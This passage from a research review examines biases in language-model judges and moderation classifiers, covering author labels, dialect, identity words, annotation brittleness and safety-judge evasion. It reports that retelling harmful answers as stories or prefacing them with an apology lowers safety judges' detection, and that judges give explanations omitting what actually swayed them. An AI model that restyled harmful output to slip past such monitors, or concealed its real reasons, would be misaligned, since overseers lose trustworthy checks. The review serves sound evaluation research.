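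The expert's top ranking is less certain because it rests on one judge and one kind of text. GPT-4o preferred factual answers attributed to an expert over those from an unknown source by 18 points, compared with 7 points for answers attributed to an ordinary human. The experiment never compared an expert's answer directly with another human's.

### Six judges and more kinds of label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, used the same method on six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The next table shows the results for stories. Each cell gives the verdict shift rate in points, followed by the percentage of explanations that mentioned the label.

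| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 8 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1 | 7 / 0 | 19 / 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0 | 45 / 1.5 | 35 / 6.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 29 / 5 | 25 / 0 | 74 / 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 65 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 46 / 5.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, changed its choice on at least 71 of the 100 pairs of stories when the dates were swapped, and never mentioned a date. Qwen 3 mentioned education in 13 per cent of its explanations, but by the reasoning above it would have had to mention it in at least 37 per cent to account for a shift of 74 points.

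On the factual questions, two of the judges' explanations mentioned the date and education far more often. The date appeared in 46 per cent of Gemma 3's explanations and 57 per cent of Qwen 3's, and education appeared in 58 and 76 per cent. The date still influenced both models, whose verdict shift rates were 37 and 32 points. The other four judges' explanations never mentioned the date on these questions and rarely mentioned education.

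Gender labels made little difference to any judge. The shifts ranged from 6 points in favour of women to 4 in favour of men, which chance could produce with 100 pairs. Ethnicity labels also had small and inconsistent effects. This may be because developers have paid a lot of attention to these two kinds of bias, though the experiment can't confirm this. The author's supposed age did matter. Claude 3 Haiku preferred stories attributed to older authors by 29 points, and Qwen 3 preferred them by 20. No judge mentioned age when explaining a choice between stories.

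### Are newer judges less affected?

Newer models have replaced most of these judges. The experiments on newer models have tested labels other than party, and their results conflict.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found that the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, possibly because of those models' reputations. To avoid this, Chae and colleagues used only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model".

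The judges rated sets of 20 story ingredients, such as a character or an event, that a model had picked from a fixed list of 200. The study used these sets instead of texts written by a model to prevent judges from recognising their own style. Each judge rated every set three times under each label, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how far each label moved the average rating from the judge's rating without a label.

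| Judge | "Your own" | "Another language model" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
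| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges rated the same set of ingredients higher, by 0.43 points on average, when the prompt said it was their own. Ratings barely depended on who had really picked the ingredients (a difference of 0.02 points), because Chae and colleagues had matched the sets for quality beforehand.

On complete research proposals, the effect was smaller and less uniform. The "your own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The direction also varies between studies. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, three of the four models agreed *less* with a statement when told they had written it.

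Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found that telling models who wrote a comment hardly changed how logical they rated it. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. The prompt attributed the comments to a human, to an AI, to one with help from the other, or to nobody. The label explained about 2 per cent of the variation in the models' ratings, and no two labels produced reliably different ratings. The 505 people who did the same task rated the fallacious comments as considerably more logical when they were attributed to a human.

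Progress alone does not explain this, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a judge in *The Silent Judge*, where labels for human and machine authorship shifted its choices between stories by 22 points. The task seems to matter more than the age of the model. A judge can find a fallacy in the comment itself, while the better of two stories is partly a matter of taste. The layout may matter too. Nahar and colleagues showed one comment with one label, whereas a prompt with two texts labelled "human" and "language model" draws attention to the contrast. They conclude that sensitivity to the source depends on the task and the model. They contrast their result with an experiment on trust, also described in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), in which both people and models trusted identical content more when it was labelled as human-written.

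### When is it reasonable to use the source?

Some of these shifts may be good judgement. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." This probably means help if the Greens say it and restrictions if the FPÖ says it. A coder who wants to know what the sentence meant to Austrian voters should take the party into account, and an answer of "neutral" would be less accurate.

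The same coder should ignore the party if the labels will be used to find out where the parties stand. Otherwise the coder will label the FPÖ's statements as hostile to immigration because the party is known to be hostile to it, and the labels will only reproduce that prior belief. The party-cue experiment leaves open which purpose the labels serve, so its main result doesn't prove that the models were wrong. The experiment does show a failure in the version where the prompt explicitly told the models to ignore the party.

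The effect of nationality on agreement is harder to defend. A person's country may help to interpret a vague remark about Taiwan, but the statements in Germani and Spitale's experiment were explicit. Whether Taiwan should be independent doesn't depend on who says so. DeepSeek's explanation gave a reason to be surprised that this author made the statement, but not a reason to disagree with it.

Dates and expertise can be legitimate evidence when a judge can't check the facts itself. An explanation of how vaccines work is more likely to be out of date if it was written in 1950, and an expert is more likely to be right than a stranger. But in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, author labels mattered more for stories than for factual answers. GPT-4o's preference for human over machine authorship was 6 points on factual answers and 16 on stories, and Qwen 3's was 7 and 25. If the judges used the labels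 as evidence of accuracy, the effect should be larger for factual answers, because stories have no facts to get wrong. Stories may leave more room for any kind of influence, which would explain the larger effect but not justify it.

In all of these experiments, researchers assigned the labels without regard to who really wrote the text, and the judges could not check them. Outside a laboratory, anyone can claim to be an expert, and a judge that gives weight to the claim rewards people for making it, whether or not it is true.

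### What explanations can't reveal

Companies and researchers often ask a judge to explain its verdict so that a person can check the reasoning. Suppose the newspaper's judge removes the comment about the councillor, which was labelled "Written by Peter Lund, a member of the opposition party", and explains that the comment "implies physical harm". The editor finds this plausible and has no reason to suspect that Lund's party affected the verdict. If the judge behaves like GPT-4o in *The Silent Judge*, the editor could read all its explanations without learning that a writer's party influences its verdicts.

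Explanations can also raise false alarms. On the factual questions in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Qwen 3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 per cent of its explanations and Gemma 3 in 25 per cent, but swapping the labels changed Qwen's choices by only 3 points on balance and Gemma's not at all. Gemma mentioned the date in 46 per cent of its explanations, and swapping the dates shifted its choices by 37 points. An auditor would have had reason for alarm in both cases, and couldn't have told from the explanations alone which one was harmful.

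Part of the problem is that the experiments, like many real systems, asked the judge to state its choice first and its reason second. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so the choice was already fixed when the explanation began, and the explanation could only justify it. The prompt also told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, which makes an explanation in those terms likely whatever the real cause was. The zero acknowledgement rates are therefore weak evidence about models that reason at length before they answer. DeepSeek Reasoner, one such model, did name the author's nationality in examples that Germani and Spitale selected, but they did not count how often this happened.

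Changing the label and running the judge again is a more direct test. The editor can submit the comment about the councillor without Lund's name, or with the name of another party, and compare the verdicts. This test doesn't rely on the model's explanation, and it works for a single disputed decision as well as for a whole system. It still needs a baseline from repeated runs with the label unchanged. It also finds only the cues someone thinks to test, which is a reason to leave out the author's details when the rule doesn't need them.

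## Does the style of a text change how it is classified?

Style can act as a shortcut that is hard to remove. The newspaper's editor can delete Peter Lund's name from a comment before a judge sees it, but cannot delete the comment's dialect, length or choice of words, because the judge has nothing else to go on. The clearest early examples come from toxicity classifiers built before chatbots were used as judges.

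### Identity words

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 per cent of all comments. About 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic, so most of the comments that contained the word must have been toxic too:

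$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{“gay”}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

The same calculation for "black" gives 11 per cent, hardly more than the average. Treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity was therefore right more often than not on Wikipedia, and doing so would have improved a model's score on an ordinary test using more Wikipedia comments.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the affected words. In tests on sentences built from templates such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything", the classifier then scored a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one 96.0% of the time, up from 95.2%. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. According to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), similar treatment reduced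 this bias in a later version of Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, but did not remove it.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services still often used group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many replies that argued against hate and too many reclaimed slurs, but missed hate expressed in coded language.

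Language models trained for moderation do better, but still not well. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five systems on HateCheck, a public set of hateful and harmless sentences. The harmless sentences in the test shared words with hateful ones, such as "We fought hard for queer rights", which uses a word that can also be an insult. The hateful sentences contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table shows the English results, and its last column gives the chance that a system ranks a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

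| System | Harmless sentences flagged (%) | Hateful sentences missed (%) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 52.7 | 60.7 | 0.43 |
| Older type of toxicity classifier | 51.8 | 42.1 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3 | 15.0 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2 | 8.6 | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 | 0.7 | 0.87 |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences than any other system, but it also ranked the sentences best. Much of its error comes from being too strict, so a higher cut-off would remove some false alarms but also miss more hate. No cut-off would bring any system close to the individual human annotators, who scored 0.99 on a comparable measure. The comparison slightly favors the annotators, because HateCheck's English set kept only sentences on which most annotators had agreed with the intended label.

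The larger Qwen model was much better than the smaller one in English, but it missed 63 per cent of the hateful sentences in Arabic and 77 per cent of those in Hindi written with Latin letters. Its ranking score on the Hindi sentences was 0.54, the same as the smaller model's.

These figures probably overstate how often the models would fail at their usual work. Their developers built them to check requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, and under such a policy a request that quotes hate speech to condemn it may well deserve a closer look. Sabadin and colleagues disclose that they work for, or advise, a company that sells a different approach to moderation.

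*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that language models' mistaken toxicity verdicts were associated with whole topics, most strongly politics. GPT-4 Turbo had stronger associations than less advanced models. Hiding a list of sensitive words from the model would not remove these associations.

### Dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a similar problem with African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. They trained a classifier on a collection of labelled tweets. Among tweets that people had labelled inoffensive, it marked 46.3 per cent of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in the English typical of white Americans. For a classifier trained on a second collection, the shares wrongly marked as abusive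 were 26.0 and 4.5 per cent.

The bias was already in the human labels, so more training on the same tweets would not have fixed it. Sap and colleagues asked people whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, counting "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The average was 0.55 without further information and 0.44 when the instructions mentioned the dialect. If annotators had wrongly labelled some harmless tweets as offensive, the classifier was marked correct when it repeated their mistakes, and its true error rate may be higher than 46.3 per cent.

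Older classifiers of this kind are still in use. Ghimire (2025) reports in *How AI Fails* that one of them, toxic-bert, scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in standard American English.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the main recent study of this question in general language models. It tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 short messages that expressed frustration or confrontation. Each message had a version in standard American English and one with the same content in African American English, which might use "ain't", leave out "is" or have a double negative. On average, the models labelled the African American English versions toxic 9.1 percentage points more often and angry 15.3 points more often. Of the 19 models, 18 showed a difference in this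 direction for toxicity and all 19 did for anger, although the difference in anger was statistically significant for only nine.

The difference between these 9 points and the older classifier's gap of 37 points does not show that models have improved, because the two studies made different comparisons. Sap and colleagues compared different tweets, which could differ in vocabulary and subject as well as dialect, while Törnberg compared two versions of the same message. Törnberg's comparison is the better test of dialect itself, but it used only twenty messages. No people rated the two versions, so it is unclear whether a double negative made some complaints sound more forceful. The models also received the texts in batches of ten that mixed both dialects, which may have drawn attention to the contrast.

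The effects were much larger when the models judged whether the tone of 15 short self-introductions was professional. They said yes 77 percentage points less often when the introductions were in African American English. Whether dialect is relevant to this judgment is debatable. Törnberg argues that the difference has no linguistic basis, since the dialect follows its own rules as strictly as any other. But many employers use "professional" to mean something close to "in standard English", and a model that has learned this usage reproduces a prejudice already in the word as well as adding its own. This defence doesn't apply to judgments of toxicity, because leaving out "is" doesn't insult anyone. It also doesn't justify the results for Llama 4 Maverick, which linked the introductions with having been in prison 22 per cent of the time when they were in African American English and never when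 they were in standard English.

Names had far weaker effects than dialect in the same study. The models called a person with a typically Black name aggressive 1.2 points more often than a person with a typically white one. When asked whether to hire the person, they said yes 3.1 points more often for a Black name but 30.5 points less often for the dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained their models against hiring bias based on names, which is easy to audit, and have overlooked dialect.

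The bias may also enter models through their training. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score highly. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models matched human preferences with 4 per cent lower accuracy on average for African American English than for mainstream English, and often gave the mainstream version of a text a higher score.

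### Harmful answers retold as a story

Dialect and identity words mostly cause false alarms, while other styles make harmful text look safe. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 chatbot answers, half of which a majority of three people had judged harmful. They had a language model rewrite each answer as bullet points, as a news report and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning, keywords and information. Four open safety judges then classified every version.

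Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful answers that a judge missed, followed by the percentage of harmless answers that it flagged.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 / 22 | 14 / 16 | 24 / 20 | 36 / 14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50 / 10 | 48 / 10 | 52 / 8 | 70 / 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4 / 12 | 2 / 12 | 4 / 16 | 2 / 18 |
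| WildGuard | 2 / 12 | 2 / 10 | 2 / 10 | 12 / 6 |

The HarmBench classifier missed three times as many harmful answers when they were written as stories. Bullet points made little difference and, if anything, helped detection. Three of the judges called more answers safe, harmful or not, when they were written as stories, so they missed more harm but also raised fewer false alarms. Llama Guard called slightly fewer answers safe when they were written as stories.

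The test used 50 harmful answers, so each answer counts for 2 percentage points. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more answers, a rise of 24 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. WildGuard missed only five more, a rise of 10 points. Even if all of its changes went in one direction, that would happen by chance about one time in 16. Llama Guard's changes are too small to interpret.

### Is a retold answer still the same answer?

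The experiment depends on the rewritten answers being as harmful as the originals. To check this, Eiras and colleagues had the rewritten answers labelled again, without showing the original labels. Agreement with the original labels was perfect for bullet points and stories and 0.99 for news.

This is a better check than most studies of rewording make, but a yes-or-no label can hide a difference of degree. One printed example is an answer about how terrorists might infiltrate a government agency. The original lists numbered methods and explains each one plainly. The story version still names the methods but adds wolves, shadows and "digital specters". A person could reasonably call both versions harmful and still find the story less useful as instructions. If so, it might be reasonable for a judge that only narrowly classed the original as harmful to pass the story. Ratings on a scale, or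 a test of how much a reader could learn from each version, would settle this better than a second round of yes-or-no labels.

The answer also depends on the policy. If the policy forbids giving practical help, turning instructions into fiction can remove some of that help. But if it requires a chatbot to refuse certain requests, answering with a story breaks the rule just as a list of instructions would. A judge without clear instructions on this has to guess, as the newspaper's judge does when deciding whether a veiled menace counts as a threat.

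Loss of usefulness probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The news versions remained factual and formal, yet the HarmBench classifier missed twice as many of them as of the originals. Llama Guard caught 49 of the 50 harmful stories, so they still contained enough harmful content for a model of modest size to detect. People who know about such weaknesses can also deliberately choose a style that gets a more favourable verdict.

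### Saying sorry first

Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a request, so an apology is a good sign that an answer is safe, unless harmful content follows it. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges with answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other safety topics. In one condition, they added a sentence of apology and refusal before an otherwise unchanged answer. In another, a model rewrote the answer to be longer without changing its meaning.

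The first of their two tests paired each answer with an altered copy of itself. The judge could choose either one as safer or declare a tie, which was the correct verdict. The second test was closer to normal use. Judges compared answers from two chatbots, and the researchers altered all of one chatbot's answers to see how much its share of wins changed. The table shows results for seven of the judges in percentage points, with positive numbers favouring the altered answer.

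| Judge | Apology, against own copy | Apology, between chatbots | Longer, against own copy | Longer, between chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −14 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −5 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 8 | −1 |

The figure near 100 per cent that other papers quote comes from a test in which the two answers differed only in the apology. Even a very slight preference will decide such a comparison every time. When the answers came from different chatbots, there were usually better reasons to prefer one of them, and the effect shrank to at most 15 points, which is still a lot if the two chatbots are closely matched. Running GPT-4 Turbo again on unchanged answers altered 5.7 per cent of its individual verdicts but moved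 the share of wins by only 0.5 points, so noise does not explain the effect. A real comparison would normally show a smaller shift, because no chatbot apologises before every answer while its rival never does.

The judges that agreed most with people were not always the least swayed by an apology. Larger models matched the human labels more often than smaller ones from the same company, but GPT-4 Turbo was more easily swayed than the smaller GPT-4o mini. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge that looks only for apologies will agree with people most of the time, so comparing its judgments with human labels may not expose the problem.

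All 11 judges are now old, and no newer test of safety judges uses the same design. The result shows that capable models could have this weakness, but not how common it is today.

### Length and polish

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts earlier studies in which GPT-4, used as a judge, tended to choose the longer of two answers of similar quality. This helped wordy chatbots win comparisons. To correct for it, one popular benchmark estimated the effect of length statistically and subtracted it.

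In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment, however, most judges slightly favored the shorter version of an answer over the longer one, and no judge's share of wins moved by more than 2.5 points. The researchers suggest that the longer answers in earlier tests often contained more information too, and preferring a more informative answer isn't a mistake. Their own result is about safety, where a longer harmful answer has no obvious advantage.

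Newer tests of general quality disagree about whether judges prefer longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* reports a preference for length of less than 0.011 in all 21 judges on MT-Bench, though this covers only one set of questions and one way of measuring. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found clear differences between judges when it padded answers with filler. On a scale where 0 means no preference, a Llama model and Google's Pro and Flash models favoured the padded answers by 0.24 to 0.44, GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude preferred the shorter answers (−0.12). When the researchers made the shorter answer incomplete by cutting it off, all of the judges chose the longer one at least 88 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude therefore rewarded completeness without rewarding padding.

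Some reward models now prefer concise answers to wordy ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. An older model, DeBERTa, chose correctly 83.7 per cent of the time when the correct solution was the wordy one but only 49.5 per cent when it was the concise one. For a newer model from AllenAI, the figures were 56.2 and 81.2 per cent. Length affected both models' choices, although it has no bearing on whether a solution is correct. If each problem paired a wordy solution with a concise one, DeBERTa chose the wordy one about 67 per cent of the time and the AllenAI model about 38 per cent. Developers may have overcorrected the earlier bias towards length, but these figures alone can't confirm that.

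Evidence on polish is similarly mixed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes an earlier experiment by Feuer and colleagues in which judges gave more weight to politeness, completeness and formatting than to factual accuracy or safety. But when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an invented source to an answer, which should have made it look better researched, no judge significantly preferred it when comparing answers from different chatbots. Several marked it down by 5 to 8 points, and may have done so because they noticed that the source was dubious.

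### Judges on unfamiliar text

Developers usually validate a safety judge on a fixed collection of answers and then use it on answers from other chatbots, which write differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined how this affects accuracy, using 6,642 human labels for answers that four open models gave to harmful requests. Some requests were sent directly and others with various jailbreaks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four safety judges did little better than guessing; three of them classified 51, 54 and 59 per cent of the answers correctly.

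Two of the four judges, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, had been right on 92 and 83 per cent of the original answers in Eiras and colleagues' experiment. A change in the kind of text may have contributed to the fall in accuracy, but the way the researchers chose the answers probably mattered more. To save effort, people labelled only the answers that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the clear refusals, which any judge gets right. The labellers agreed with StrongREJECT on just 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22 per cent.

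This selection makes a score of 50 per cent look worse than it is. A judge that gave the same verdict as StrongREJECT on every answer would call everything in the balanced subset harmful and be right exactly half the time, however well it handled the refusals that the screening had removed. The near-chance scores therefore mean that the four judges were poor at catching StrongREJECT's mistakes. That is still a serious failing, because an automatic safety test would count these answers as successful jailbreaks.

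Differences within the selected set are better evidence that the kind of text matters. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and up to 58 per cent of Gemma 27B's. Making the judges stricter or more lenient would not have helped much. JailJudge, another of the four judges, had a 0.48 to 0.64 chance of ranking a harmful Llama answer above a harmless one, depending on the jailbreak. However, the two models' answers differed in content as well as style, and no answers were rewritten to separate the effects of style from those of content.

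The human annotators marked an answer as harmful if the chatbot went along with any part of the request, even if its instructions would not have worked. A judge that marks an answer as harmful only if its content could do damage would label a confident but useless answer differently, whatever its style.

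## Do human annotators shift in the same way?

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on how a question is worded, so a language model judge whose verdicts change with the wording may be no worse than the people it replaces. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), an early study, tested nine models on survey questions with the kinds of wording changes known to shift people's answers. The models generally did not shift as people do, and they also reacted to changes that had no significant effect on people.

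Two later experiments on judging text point the same way. In the party-cue experiment by Vallejo Vera and Driggers, models also reacted to the names of centre parties, which had left human coders unmoved. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ten annotators who worked from the same paraphrased instructions as the models had a kappa of 0.80, compared with about 0.40 for the models. (The annotators' Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.63, which is odd, because the two measures usually come out close together.)

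### The same edits for people and models

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, made the comparison more systematically. They had five open models, from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.3 70B, label texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion. Each model labelled each text 100 times under each of about 40 versions of the instruction. For offensiveness and emotion, they also recruited people in the United States. Ten people labelled each text under each of ten versions, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task.

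For every edited version, the researchers measured how far the spread of answers moved away from the spread under the original. If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of each label under the two versions, and $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical. It averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. People may look less steady partly because ten answers give a much rougher estimate of the shares than a hundred do, and two rough estimates will differ even if nothing has changed. Nobody gave people the original instruction twice to measure this noise, but one edit comes close to that test. Replacing "or" with "and" before the last label can hardly matter, yet it produced a divergence of 0.31 or 0.32 in people,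 compared with an average of 0.06 or less in models.

The table gives the average divergence for the five models and the figure for people. An asterisk marks edits that changed people's answers significantly.

| Change to the instruction | Offensiveness, models | Offensiveness, people | Emotion, models | Emotion, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" instead of "or" | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
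| Labels in capitals | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Spelling errors in labels | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.34* |
| Labels in another order | 0.27 | 0.32* | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Request to be careful | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.34* |
| Request for a confidence score | 0.35 | 0.33* | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Definitions added | 0.27 | 0.33* | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Different labels | 0.33 | 0.33* | 0.42 | 0.44* |
| Scale from 1 to 7 | 0.47 | 0.35* | – | – |
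| Request for a reason | – | – | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Replacing the labels shifted the judgments of both annotators and models on both tasks, which is unsurprising because "strong" and "offensive" differ slightly in meaning. Capital letters were the clearest example of a change that affected only the models. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the five models, reacted to them least (0.11 and 0.04).

Li, Papay and Klinger conclude that spelling errors and reversed labels affect people less than models. The size of the shifts supports this, but each edit changed people's answers significantly on one task. In emotion labelling, a request to be careful also changed people's answers, but it barely affected the models. The significance test may find too many effects because it treats all answers as independent, although each person labelled 20 texts. It could also easily miss small effects, because each text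 had only ten answers.

### Fourteen political science tasks

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, by Nakamura, Tan and Yean, tests whether models disagree with human coders more than the coders disagree with each other. This may matter more than the effect of capital letters to a researcher who wants to replace human coders. Nakamura, Tan and Yean took one yes-or-no category from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a sentence in a party manifesto uses moral language or whether a speech at an Indian village assembly is about the allocation of funds. Thirteen models and three human coders labelled the same 100 texts per study with the same codebook.

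Agreement among the human annotators varied widely across tasks. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, which is no better than chance. The researchers therefore split the tasks into two halves at an alpha of 0.4.

| | Seven more reliable tasks | Seven less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
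| Agreement of models with people (alpha, without Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Chance that two models differ when people are unanimous | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Chance that two models differ when people are split | 25.0% | 23.9% |

The last two rows use Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answer "yes". By this measure, models disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts that divided the human coders as on texts that did not.

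Nakamura and colleagues also compared each model with one coder at a time, after sorting the texts by whether the other two coders agreed. On the more reliable tasks, models matched the third coder 89 per cent of the time when the other two agreed and 66 per cent when they didn't. The published agreement rates imply that the third coder matched two agreeing colleagues about 93 per cent of the time, so the models came close to a human coder on these texts. When two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third coder's label decides the majority, so the models sided with the human majority on about two thirds of the divided texts. That is more than the half expected by chance, which suggests that some of the dissenting human labels were mistakes rather than equally good readings.

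### How good were the human coders?

The three coders were the authors, doctoral students who knew what they hoped to find. They did not train on the tasks, run a pilot round or discuss difficult cases. They skipped these steps deliberately, because discussion would have given them information that the models lacked, but this probably made the human benchmark too low. A trained team would agree more often, and the models might not match it. The researchers had also drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, so the wording may have suited models particularly well.

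Several checks weaken these objections. For three other studies, the researchers used detailed codebooks written by other people. In one of these studies, on nostalgia in party manifestos, the original coders agreed with each other at an average alpha of 0.56, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them at 0.54. The researchers' own alpha was 0.55, so at least on this task they were about as consistent as the original team.

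They also recruited five specialists with doctorates, two for a task on climate security and three for one on World Bank fiscal policy. Each specialist labelled 20 texts. The models had disagreed least on half of these texts and most on the other half. Specialists agreed with each other 93 per cent of the time on the first half but only 60 per cent on the second, where chance agreement would be 50 per cent. The test is small, but it is good evidence that some of these texts have no clear answer under the codebook, because even specialists disagreed about them.

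Crowd workers were a weaker benchmark. The researchers recruited 165 of them in the United States, gave each one 20 texts from a single task, and found that they agreed with the coders less than the models did. On the specialists' easy texts, pairs of crowd workers gave the same label only 60 per cent of the time. The cause was probably inattention rather than ambiguity, since the specialists agreed on nearly all of these texts. Comparing models with crowd workers may therefore make the models look good merely because the workers were not paying attention.

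### Sixty-four versions of the prompt

The main comparison used one prompt per task. In an appendix, Nakamura and colleagues switched six parts of the prompt on and off: the role given to the model, the definition of the topic, the classification rules, the wording of the labels, the description of the data and a cue to reason step by step. They gave the resulting $2^6 = 64$ versions to seven open models. They also ran each model ten times on one prompt at a temperature of 1, which allows a lot of randomness.

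The first two columns of figures cover the more reliable tasks and show the chance that two of the 64 prompts lead to different labels. The last two cover all 14 tasks and show the share of texts whose label changed at least once in ten identical runs. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Prompts differ, people unanimous | Prompts differ, people split | Runs differ, people unanimous | Runs differ, people split |
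|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 4.1 | 16.5 | 11.2 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.7 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.3 | 16.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.8 | 15.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.2 | 13.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4 | 18.1 | 13.1 | 30.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6 | 17.3 | 11.9 | 15.0 |

For six of the seven models, the prompt affected labels significantly more on texts that people disagreed about. Mistral 7B, the oldest, was about equally unstable whether or not people disagreed, so its instability seems to come from the model rather than the texts. Random variation between runs explains little of the effect in Gemma 3 27B, whose label changed in repeated runs on only 2 per cent of the texts people disagreed about. It could explain a good deal more of the effect in gpt-oss-20B.

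Most of the 64 prompt versions change more than the wording. When a prompt omits the classification rules, the model has to infer them, and its labels will naturally vary on borderline texts. The experiment therefore shows that missing instructions matter most when a text is unclear, but not whether a paraphrase has the same effect. It also did not include any of the GPT-5 or Claude models from the main comparison.

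### When context moves people too

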